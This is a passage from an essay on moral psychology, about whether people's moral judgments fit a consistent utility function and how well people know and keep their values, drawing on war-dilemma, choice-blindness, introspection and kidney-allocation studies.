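Each scenario put between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk. Each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so sacrificing as many civilians as the scenario allowed always minimized total deaths. Fifteen scenarios included options between the two extremes. Subjects went through all 21 scenarios twice. In one round, B's civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

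Subjects could easily contradict themselves. In one scenario, they could spare 2 million civilians and save no soldiers, spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, or spare no civilians and save 7 million soldiers. Suppose a subject chooses to spare the 2 million. In another scenario, she spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, although she could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 2 million soldiers. Her first answer implies that sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers is at least as right as sparing 1 million and saving 3 million. Her second answer implies that sparing 1 million and saving 3 million is at least as right as sparing 2 million and saving 2 million, which is plainly better than sparing 2 million and saving no soldiers. A subject could contradict herself in this way up to 152 times over the 21 scenarios.

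These are the results for the round in which neither group was willing:

| Group | Never violated GARP | Median violations |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 71% | 0 |
| Subjects who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Simulated: responding to incentives | about 0% | 45 |
| Simulated: answering at random | about 0% | 61 |

To simulate people who merely responded to incentives, the researchers drew each answer at random from the answers that real subjects had given to that scenario. These simulated people saved more soldiers when bombing was more effective, as the real ones did on average, but they had no ranking of their own. In the other two rounds, the simulated people's median fell to 38 and 36 GARP violations, while the share of real subjects with no violations rose to 77 or 78 percent.

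Among people who compromised, between 58 and 64 percent had no violations, depending on the round, and around nine in ten had seven or fewer. These are the fairest figures because they exclude people who gave the same extreme answer every time and so couldn't contradict themselves.

Guzmán and colleagues argue that nobody could be this consistent by conscious reasoning. The scenarios contain 29 different outcomes, so a subject would have to track up to 435 relations between them. The researchers conclude that an unconscious process finds the best option each time, and that consistency is a by-product.

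This argument doesn't account for some simple rules. Suppose someone always sacrifices half of the civilians, rounding in the civilians' favor when the number is odd. She compromises whenever there are at least two million civilians to trade, keeps no record of her earlier answers, and never violates GARP in any of the 21 scenarios. Someone who carefully weighed the lives and found halfway best would give the same answers. This rule can't explain the results as a whole, because someone following it would save about the same share of soldiers however effective the bombing was, while the subjects saved a larger share when it was more effective. But some of the consistent compromisers could have used this rule, or another that we can't distinguish from weighing.

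The subjects were American adults who took the survey online in 2016 for a dollar. They had no stake in the war, and their answers had no consequences.

### What the fitted function recommends

Guzmán and colleagues fitted a rightness function to the average answers. It has two adjustable numbers: the weight on civilians' lives, and an elasticity, which determines how strongly the answers respond when bombing saves more or fewer soldiers. The fitted elasticity was close to 2 in every round. If we round it to exactly 2, the function becomes

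rightness = √(weight × civilians spared) + √((1 − weight) × soldiers saved).

The square roots make compromises attractive, because the first million people saved in either group add more rightness than the next million. In one of the 21 scenarios, 3 million civilians and 6 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian sacrificed saved two soldiers. The scenario offered four options.

| Civilians spared, soldiers saved (millions) | Rightness if weight is 0.61 | Rightness if weight is 0.80 |
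|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2, 2 | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| 1, 4 | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| 0, 6 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

As before, the weight is 0.61 when neither group was willing and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The typical respondent would therefore sacrifice 2 million civilians to save conscripts but only 1 million to save volunteers.

If subjects could pick any number, the best option would be the one where sparing one more civilian adds exactly as much rightness as losing two more soldiers takes away. With these square roots, that happens when

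soldiers saved ÷ civilians spared = 2² × (1 − weight) ÷ weight.

The number of soldiers saved is 6 million minus twice the number of civilians spared. The typical respondent, with a weight of 0.61, saves about 2.56 soldiers for each civilian spared, so she spares about 1.3 million civilians and saves about 3.4 million soldiers. For a respondent with a weight of 0.80 the ratio is 1, so she spares 2 million civilians and saves 2 million soldiers. If each civilian death saved three soldiers instead of two, the 2² would become 3², and the balance would shift sharply toward the soldiers.

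With a weight of 0.80, one more civilian is worth two more soldiers when equal numbers of each group survive. This exchange rate changes with the numbers of survivors, so the weight doesn't mean that a civilian always counts four times as much as a soldier. The typical respondent's judgments are consistent, but they could still be wrong. A utilitarian would object to them because she thinks a life is worth the same however many others survive, and that the right choice in every scenario is to bomb until the war ends.

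### Whether people can weigh the ban on harm

In *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure*, Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene set out to explain why philosophical dilemmas resist resolution. On their account, if Ana can't decide between tea and coffee, she has two preferences and can weigh one against the other. But they suggested that the feeling against harming an innocent person works as an absolute demand, which can't be weighed against anything. Greene has compared this feeling to an alarm rather than a currency. Cushman and Greene acknowledged that their proposal was speculative and called for a test.

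If they were right, a person whose alarm goes off should find no middle option acceptable. Killing 1 million civilians breaks the ban just as killing 3 million does, and it also fails to minimize the deaths. But 71 percent of subjects compromised in at least one round. These choices weren't accidental, since 85 percent of those who compromised in a round did so at least three times in it.

This is strong evidence that most people can weigh harm to innocents against other things, at least in this dilemma, but it doesn't show that everyone can. Of the 1,745 subjects, 367 gave the same extreme answer in both rounds, and some of them may have followed a ban they would not weigh against anything. The dilemma may also have been too remote to provoke a strong emotional reaction. Nobody in it kills with their own hands, and Greene's research suggests that physical force is a large part of why people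 recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge. The dilemma does have three features that Guzmán and colleagues say make people less willing to accept harm: the victims are other people, their deaths are the means to the goal, and the deaths are avoidable.

In a 2023 letter, Greene replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. He cited later work in which he and Amitai Shenhav proposed that the brain combines emotional aversion and estimates of the benefits into one overall judgment. He argued that the theory also allows people to respond to incentives.

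In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) object that Greene doesn't address their central finding that people's compromises were consistent with each other. Their simulated people also responded to incentives, but had a median of 45 consistency violations. Cosmides and colleagues add that the research on integration asked people to rate extreme acts, so we can't use it to predict how many civilians someone would sacrifice when she can choose the number.

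They are right that Greene's newer position makes no clear prediction here, but he could easily add one. If the mind combines aversion and benefits into a score for each option and then picks the option with the highest score, its answers will satisfy GARP however many processes supply the inputs. The two sides would still disagree about where the inputs come from, but both would accept that people have something like a utility function for the dilemma they are facing. Other researchers are ready to give up the dual-process theory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticizes the evidence for it, and *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) describes solving a dilemma as weighing two principles and deciding which takes precedence.

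### One function or many

Guzmán and colleagues think each rightness function is temporary, so they don't claim that people have a single moral utility function. They point out that 78 percent of subjects answered differently in their two rounds, and about half of these had no violations in either round. They take this as evidence that the subjects built one function, used it, and then replaced it with another.

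A lasting function could produce the same answers, though. Ana might have one permanent ranking that gives different weights to conscripts, volunteers, civilians who supported a war and civilians who opposed it. She would then answer the two rounds differently because they involve different people, without building a new ranking. We can't tell from the experiment which account is correct, because each round compares only one kind of civilian with one kind of soldier.

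Researchers could test whether people's exchange rates are consistent across dilemmas. Suppose Ana thinks that an hour of help for her brother matters as much as two hours for her friend, and that an hour for her friend matters as much as three hours for her colleague. If she has one lasting utility function, and these rates don't depend on how many hours she has already given, an hour for her brother must matter as much as six hours for her colleague. If she says four, she could pass GARP in each comparison and still have no single utility function that fits her judgments about all three people.

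### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

Someone who judges two versions of a dilemma differently may be inconsistent, or the versions may differ in a way that matters. Few people would call Guzmán and colleagues' subjects inconsistent for caring whether soldiers had volunteered. People who accept a risk have less reason to complain if they are harmed, so if someone has to be harmed, it should be volunteers before conscripts.

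The researchers used this idea to make a testable prediction. Compared with the round in which nobody was willing, a subject should never sacrifice fewer civilians when the civilians support the war, or more civilians when the soldiers are volunteers. Across all 21 scenarios, 69 percent of subjects never did either, compared with less than 1 percent of simulated people who only responded to incentives. Even among subjects who didn't simply repeat one extreme answer, 62 percent never did either.

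People's moral judgments also change with the wording of a choice, which nobody would defend as a reason to judge differently. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600. Under the first, "200 people will be saved". The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people chose the first. When Tversky and Kahneman instead said that 400 people would die under the first program, most people chose the second. Critics have suggested that some subjects read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions don't mean the same thing to them.

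The order of the questions also affects people's judgments. People who have just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge tend to judge diverting a trolley with a switch more harshly than people who consider the switch first. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe how Cushman and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel looked for this effect in philosophers, who are supposed to check their intuitions against principles, by testing about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. The published study reported that order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and that it even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

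In a second paper, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some philosophers to think about other ways of describing the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had a stable opinion about them, were no less affected than the rest.

People may settle on a trade-off almost arbitrarily and then stick to it, which would help reconcile these results with the consistency that subjects showed about the war. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found this pattern in 2003 when they asked people to price unfamiliar things. An irrelevant number at the start moved all of a person's prices up or down, but the prices still made sense relative to each other. If moral judgment works like this, a subject's first war scenario could influence the weight she uses in the next twenty.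 She would pass GARP, but a different first scenario would have given her a different ranking. The order of the scenarios was random and the data are public, so researchers could check whether the first scenario had this effect.

Many philosophers would say that a difference between two versions is morally relevant if a person would still judge them differently after seeing them together. Ana would happily explain why volunteers are different from conscripts, but she would be embarrassed to learn that her view of the switch depended on which question came first. However, seeing two versions together can change what people care about. Bartels (2008) asked people about policies that deliberately caused some harm to prevent a greater one. When people judged such a decision on its own, their approval depended on how strongly they endorsed moral rules against harm. When they judged it alongside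 the alternative of letting the greater harm happen, they went by the total harm, regardless of whether someone had caused it or allowed it.

A utilitarian might say that seeing the two totals side by side helped people realize that the distinction doesn't matter. Someone who believes in the distinction could reply that the totals distracted people from it. Which ranking we attribute to a person then depends on which way of asking we trust, and more consistency tests won't settle that. It would help to know whether Ana applies the same distinction elsewhere. If she treats volunteers differently in war, she should also do so in a risky medical trial, unless she can explain why the trial is different.

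### An option that nobody chooses

The war experiment also left out options that were simply worse than another, since every option subjects saw was better than the others for at least one group. Such options often make people's choices inconsistent. For example, a product can sell better next to a slightly worse version of itself, even if nobody buys the worse one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

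*Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024) tested whether adding an inferior option changes people's moral choices. It adapted gambles from a study by Douglas Wedell, keeping the numbers but turning the gambles into rescue plans after a natural disaster. Suppose plan A has a 40 percent chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30 percent chance of saving 33. On average they save almost the same number, 10 and 9.9. Now add a third plan with a 40 percent chance of saving 22 people. It has the same chance of success as A but saves fewer people, so nobody should pick it. Adding a plan like this makes people choose A more often, even though it seems to have no bearing on whether A is better than B. If the third plan is instead a worse version of B, such as a 25 percent chance of saving 33, more people choose B.

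Ana's choice about her spare room had the same problem, because she switched from her colleague to her brother when an arsonist applied. Anyone who chooses A in the first case and B in the second has rejected each plan in favor of the other, and no utility function that strictly ranks the two plans can produce both choices. In Wedell's study of gambles, the same person switched in this way in roughly 15 to 20 percent of cases, and Hao and Lewis found a nearly identical pattern with the rescue plans, so people chose consistently most of the time. Hao and Lewis also report earlier research by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann in which scenarios based on the trolley problem produced such reversals even in experts in ethics.

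Hao and Lewis's other dilemmas included non-numerical values, and the strength of the effect varied between these dilemmas. This is partly because people ranked the options differently on those values, and a third option can make A look good only to someone who thinks that option is worse than A.

The plans in these experiments are usually close to equal in value, so a person who switches between them loses very little. She could even be indifferent, and then either choice would fit her utility function. But indifference alone doesn't explain why adding a third plan shifts so many people's choices in the same direction.

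Hao and Lewis think someone doing her best to maximize utility with limited mental resources might still make these reversals. If Ana can only roughly judge how good plans A and B are, she may be unsure which is better, but she can see at once that A beats the third plan. That gives her a small reason to think A is good, and she has no similar reason for B, so it is sensible to choose A when the two seem about equal. Ana could therefore have a utility function and still reverse her choices, because she has only a rough idea of the numbers it assigns.

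## How well can people know their own values?

If Ana has only a rough idea of the numbers her utility function assigns, she may find it hard to tell anyone what she values. She might not realize that something matters to her, such as whether she causes a harm herself or only lets it happen. She might know that she cares about her promise and about her brother's health but misjudge how much each one counts when they conflict. She might even know her values and their weights but still be wrong about why she judged as she did on Saturday, unaware that her brother phoning first had decided it.

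Someone can know one of these things without knowing the others. Many experiments on self-knowledge ask people to explain a particular choice, so it is easy to overstate what they show about how well people know their values.

### Influences people don't notice

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

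Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by guessing, based on common ideas about why people make such choices. In other experiments, they found that people who only read about a situation gave much the same reasons as those who had been in it.

Critics have replied that the shoppers' explanations may have been true but incomplete. If a shopper inspected the pairs from left to right and the last one felt softest, she did choose it for that reason, even though its position had affected how it felt. The experiment also reveals little about values, because presumably nobody values stockings for being on the right. A shopper could know exactly how much she cares about softness without knowing that position had influenced her judgment of it.

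Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser ran a more relevant experiment in 2006, testing three distinctions that affect moral judgments. People tend to judge a harm more harshly if someone causes it by acting rather than by failing to act, if it is a means to a goal rather than a side effect, and if it involves physical contact. Participants judged pairs of cases that differed in only one of these ways, and the researchers asked those who judged the two cases differently to explain why. About 80 percent gave an adequate explanation when the difference was between acting and not acting, about 60 percent when it was physical contact, and only about a third when it was between a means and a side effect.

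Many people therefore apply a moral distinction that they can't state. Similarly, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that groups who didn't endorse this distinction still responded to it. By contrast, some of Cushman, Young and Hauser's participants could say that physical contact had influenced them, but they didn't think it should have.

People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and they would recognize many of the rules if someone explained them. They may know their values in the same way. Being unable to state a principle is weaker evidence that someone doesn't know it than rejecting it after hearing it clearly described.

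### Judgments that outlast their reasons

In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed some thirty students about several odd but supposedly harmless acts, to see what happens when people run out of reasons for a moral judgment. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once while traveling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said that this was wrong and mentioned dangers such as birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many dropped the reason but still thought the act was wrong, and some said that they just knew it was. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, and he takes it as evidence that the intuition comes first and the reasons later.

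Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) objected that the students may have had good reasons. When they asked people about the story, many didn't believe its claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that incest was wrong even if it harmed no one. After the researchers set both groups aside, almost none of their 53 participants counted as dumbfounded.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't prove that the reason produced the judgment. People who endorsed a reason often hadn't mentioned it beforehand, and they often failed to apply it to other cases. For example, someone who condemns the siblings because their plan could have gone wrong should object to boxing for the same reason.

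This reply is fair, and it suggests that people are often wrong about why they condemn the siblings, but they may still know what they value. If Ana objects to incest in itself, "it's just wrong" is an accurate report of what she values. A utilitarian would also run out of reasons if someone kept asking her why suffering is bad.

### Defending the opposite view

Some experiments get people to explain choices they never made. In the first of these, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and explained why. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenters used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 percent of these swaps at the time, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Some praised features that only the rejected face had.

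Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, adapted the trick to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues in Sweden. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale would now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted.

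The experimenters then asked participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. They had reversed two of the three statements. Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the participants' original answers. By the raters' unanimous judgment, 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

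Participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when the trick turned a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Politically active people did catch more reversals in statements about current issues than in statements about general principles.

Hall and colleagues point out that their results are hard to reconcile with theories that moral judgment is based on gut feelings, because the reversed statements should then have felt wrong to participants. They also argue against concluding that participants had no real opinions, because the issues were prominent in Swedish public debate.

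Another possibility is that participants knew their values but not how much weight they gave each one. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety already has arguments for and against monitoring email. If the form shows that she favored safety, she can sincerely argue for it. She may also trust the form more than her memory. People who noticed a reversal tended to assume that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

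Some evidence also suggests that people keep traces of their original opinions. In an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), participants were less confident about their reversed answers than about their real ones, even when they didn't notice the reversal.

### When people can report their weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, got results much more favorable to self-knowledge. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies and had them make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers estimated each feature's weight from the choices and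 compared these weights with the reports.

They measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 if the reported and estimated weights rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

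People might achieve this just by watching what they choose, as an outsider could. To test that, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who guessed the weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. This is good evidence that people don't explain their choices only by guessing as an outsider would. The results also surprised experts. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

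Participants were less accurate about how they had used their weights. They could have added up all nine features, looked at just one, or taken some other shortcut. Between 35 and 47 percent identified their method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Ana might therefore know how much her promise matters to her but be wrong about whether she weighs it against her brother's needs or ignores one of the two. Her confidence wouldn't be a good guide, because people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others.

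People probably find it harder to report how they make moral choices. Nobody gives Ana a table of the morally relevant features in real life, and Morris and colleagues suspect that people may be motivated not to notice social biases in their choices. Participants in their studies also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people repeatedly decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants who finished the whole study rated how much each of eight features had influenced them, from −3 to 3, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from their decisions. The two seem to have differed most among people who gave the most stable answers when a question was repeated. These people relied on few features but reported that more features mattered.

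This is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words. Keswani and colleagues compare the groups with each other and give no overall measure of accuracy.

The rating scale could also have created some of the gap. Suppose one feature accounts for 79 percent of the influence on Ana's choices and three others for 7 percent each. If she gives the first the maximum rating of 3 and the others a 1, the lowest rating above zero, her ratings imply weights of 50 percent and about 17 percent each. She would seem not to know her weights even if she knew them exactly, because she couldn't report them on this scale.

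Together, these experiments suggest that people can often report how heavily they weigh the considerations in front of them. They are much worse at detecting influences they never thought to look for.

### Whether there was anything to know

If Ana turns out to be bad at reporting her moral weights, that would fit both the utility view and the view that morality is several modules. A mind can use a function without being able to describe it, as Guzmán and colleagues think it does with the rightness function. If morality is several modules, Ana might feel the judgment each module produces without any sense of how the modules affect one another.

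She might also fail to report a weight because it didn't exist until someone asked. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky criticizing people who say that they know what they want but can't quite express it. He thought this view of the self was too simple, because "our goals themselves are ambiguous."

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other one. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when they need one, using a method that depends on the question.

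In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar pattern in choices about human lives. One road-safety program would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only about 4 percent of their answers implied that the program that saved more lives was better.

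Suppose Ana fills in $40 million as the cost of the safer program. She is willing to pay $28 million more to save 70 more people, or $400,000 each. At the real price of $55 million, saving them costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 each. By her own figures she should choose the cheaper program, but most people who simply had to choose picked the safer one. The researchers suggest that people who have to choose go by whatever seems most important, in this case lives, whereas people who have to fill in a number pay more attention to the rate of exchange.

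If Ana has a lasting utility function, at least one of these methods must distort it. If she constructs her preferences, each method may create a different weight that didn't exist before. A researcher could try to tell these explanations apart by measuring in several ways how much she values her brother's care relative to her promise. He could ask her to choose between options, fill in missing hours and advise a stranger, and vary the order of these tasks.

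If she has one lasting utility function and makes some random errors, her answers should scatter around the same weight. If each method distorts her answers in its own way, the answers should differ between methods in the same way regardless of order. If she has several modules, anything that affects only one of them should shift the weight in a predictable direction. For example, a photograph of her brother in hospital might raise the weight on his care without changing her other trade-offs. If she constructs her weights as she answers, her first answer should influence the later ones, as an arbitrary first number did when Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to name prices.

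The researcher could also secretly reverse one of her answers and ask her again a week later. If she already had a settled weight, she should drift back to it, but if she constructs her weights, the false answer could become the starting point for a new weight. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes studies in which people liked a rejected option more after experimenters passed it off as their choice. These effects appeared within seconds, but Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that reversing people's political answers could still affect their attitudes a week later.

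Such results favor construction, at least for questions people haven't made up their minds about. They don't imply that Ana could construct just any preference. Guzmán and colleagues' subjects adjusted their answers sensibly when the soldiers were volunteers, so something about their values persisted from one set of dilemmas to the next. Even the accurate reports of weights for homes and films are consistent with construction, because participants could have developed their weights over 100 choices and then reported them. To test this, researchers could ask people for their weights before they choose anything.

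### Telling a value from a bias

These tests help only if we can decide which answers express Ana's values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't decide this from behavior alone. They were studying how a machine might work out what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to anyone who tries this.

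They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, assigns a value to each thing she might do in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behavior and contains all her skill, forgetfulness and bias. An observer sees only the combined result, p(R). For any behavior and any values whatsoever, there is some planner that would produce that behavior from those values. For example, these are two explanations of why Ana spends Saturday with her brother:

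- Helping him is worth 1 to her and neglecting him is worth −1, and she always does what she values most.
- Helping him is worth −1 to her and neglecting him is worth 1, and she always does what she values least.

The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts exactly the same behavior. We can construct such an explanation for any person. Let −p be a planner that does with any set of values whatever p would do with the opposite values. Then −p combined with −R gives the same behavior as p combined with R. Watching Ana for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behavior in every possible situation.

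Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't find the right explanation by picking the simplest one, as scientists often do when theories fit the evidence equally well, because reversing both parts makes the explanation hardly any longer. Some useless explanations are probably even simpler than the sensible one, such as that Ana values whatever she does, or that she values nothing and just behaves as she does. A realistic account would have to describe all her biases in detail, including how much an irrelevant number changes the price she would pay for something, and why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

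In real disputes, the competing explanations are more plausible. Someone who chooses the safer road program may place a very high value on life, or she may value life less but habitually decide by the most important feature. Someone who condemns pushing a man off a footbridge may value not using people as a means, or she may value only the number of lives saved but have a strong aversion to physical force that distorts her judgment.

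A habit can be just as hard to classify when we know where it came from. In one story, which may not be true, psychology students looked interested whenever their professor walked to the left side of the room and bored whenever he walked to the right. By the end of term he was giving his whole lecture from the left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. We could say that he had an irrational bias toward the left, or that he valued attention and had learned how to get it without realizing. If he kept standing there the next term, in front of students who didn't care where he stood, it would be unclear whether he was still acting on that value.

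We can't reliably find people's real values by asking what their habits evolved to do. Evolution favored a desire for sex because it led to children, but people who use contraception aren't making a mistake about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also reject the assumption that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Asking Ana doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior. To learn from it, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows her values well enough to report them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what someone values and what counts as reasoning well. They argue that people must already share many of these assumptions, since people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree.

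For example, nearly everyone, including Ana, would call it a bias if the order of two questions changed her answer. But people's judgments of their own rationality aren't fixed either. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about how to answer Allais's problem, and some changed their minds about which answer was rational.

The distinction between a means and a side effect is harder to classify. Most people whose judgments follow it can't state it, which makes it look like a bias. But many philosophers defend it after thinking about it for years, and a person who learned that it guided her judgments might be glad to have it put into words. A utilitarian would treat it as an error and give Ana a utility function that counts only the deaths. Someone who accepts the distinction would give her a function that also counts how the deaths came about, and both functions can fit everything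 she does.

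## What happens to a utility function when values change?

Both functions may fit everything Ana has done so far, but she could still judge differently later. Suppose she put her brother ahead of her friend last Saturday, by 55 points to 45. A month later both need her again, and she puts her friend first.

Ana may have learned that a nurse now spends Saturdays with her brother, so a visit from Ana would do him less good. Suppose the visit's score for his care falls from 100 to 40. The visit is then worth 0.55 × 40 = 22 points, and her friend ranks higher, with 45.

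Or she may have had no lasting reason. Perhaps she slept badly, or her friend happened to phone first. Researchers call this kind of variation noise. If she faced the same choice a day later, she would probably put her brother first again.

Her weights may have changed. After watching her friend go through a divorce alone, she might take promises to friends more seriously, so the promise now has a weight of 0.55 and her brother's care 0.45. The totals swap, although she has learned nothing new about this Saturday.

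Finally, she may have acquired a new value, such as helping people who have nobody else to turn to. Her friend is in that position and her brother isn't. If the weights are now 0.4 for care, 0.35 for the promise and 0.25 for helping someone isolated, her brother gets 40 points and her friend gets 60.

New weights and new values change Ana's utility function, but new facts and noise don't. We could treat a new value as a change in weights by saying that isolation was always in her table with a weight of 0. But if it had never occurred to her that isolation mattered, she couldn't have said how her options scored on it.

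A utility function describes preferences at a particular time, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require those preferences to stay the same. Ana could therefore satisfy the axioms every day of her life and still have a different utility function at sixty than at twenty. Even if the mind builds a temporary rightness function for each dilemma, as Guzmán and colleagues propose, something must set the function's weights, and whatever sets them could stay the same or change.

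### Noise and drift

Keswani and colleagues used their kidney experiment to measure how often people's answers change. The 404 people they analyzed each completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. In each session they made 60 choices, each between two patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order so that people wouldn't recognize them.

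When people saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already found a similar pattern in two smaller experiments. They analyzed answers from 19 people in one and 52 in the other, given in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, people departed from their usual answer about 1 percent of the time. When opinion was divided, they did so 10 to 15 percent of the time. In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, while the second would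 gain 20 years. The larger experiment asked people to confirm every choice, and they changed less than 2 percent of them, so the departures didn't come from selecting the wrong patient by accident.

It is tempting to conclude that people's values changed from one day to the next. But a fixed utility function with some noise would produce the same reversals. In the standard model, which the researchers in both studies used to estimate people's weights, the chance of choosing A over B is

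1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is A's utility minus B's, relative to the size of the noise.

| Utility gap | Chance of the usual answer | Chance of departing from it | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 21.0% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

A person's two answers differ if she gives her usual answer once and the other answer once, in either order. With a gap of 2, the chance of this is 2 × 0.881 × 0.119, or 21 percent. With a gap of 0.2, her two answers differ almost half the time, even though her values haven't changed. Gaps from about 2.75 down to 1.4 would make her depart from her usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, which is the whole range that Keswani and colleagues found.

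The model also predicts that people will reverse themselves most often when two options are close in value, and they do. In the divisive cases, Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between how stable a person's answers were and how far apart the two patients were under that person's estimated weights. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so they don't seem to have been careless. Some may have been indifferent between the two patients.

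Much of the instability in judgments about sacrificing lives also seems to be noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave people the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save five. Between the first two rounds, 14 percent of the judgments switched sides, by an average of 3.6 points on a seven-point scale. Those who had switched once were more likely to switch again in the third round, whereas judgments changed for good reasons should mostly have lasted. Only 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas because they had thought about it or discussed it.

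The weights can also vary randomly. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish random variation in a person's answers from random variation in the preferences behind them. In the second case, Ana's weight on care might be 0.50 one day and 0.60 the next, but average 0.55 over a year. They contrast both with lasting changes, in which a person drops some considerations, adds others or replaces their values.

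Drift is a better sign of lasting change than reversals are. If Ana's weights are gradually changing, her answers this week should resemble last week's more than last year's. If she has a fixed function and a constant amount of noise, the time between two sessions should not affect how similar her answers are.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in how people decide by fitting a separate model to each of a person's sessions. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, while models of different people agreed 73 to 75 percent of the time. Models fitted to an imaginary person who always followed the same rule agreed 88 percent of the time, and the researchers took the gap between 80 and 88 percent as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the imaginary person never made mistakes, and models of a real person who did would also have agreed less than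 88 percent of the time, even if that person's utility function never changed.

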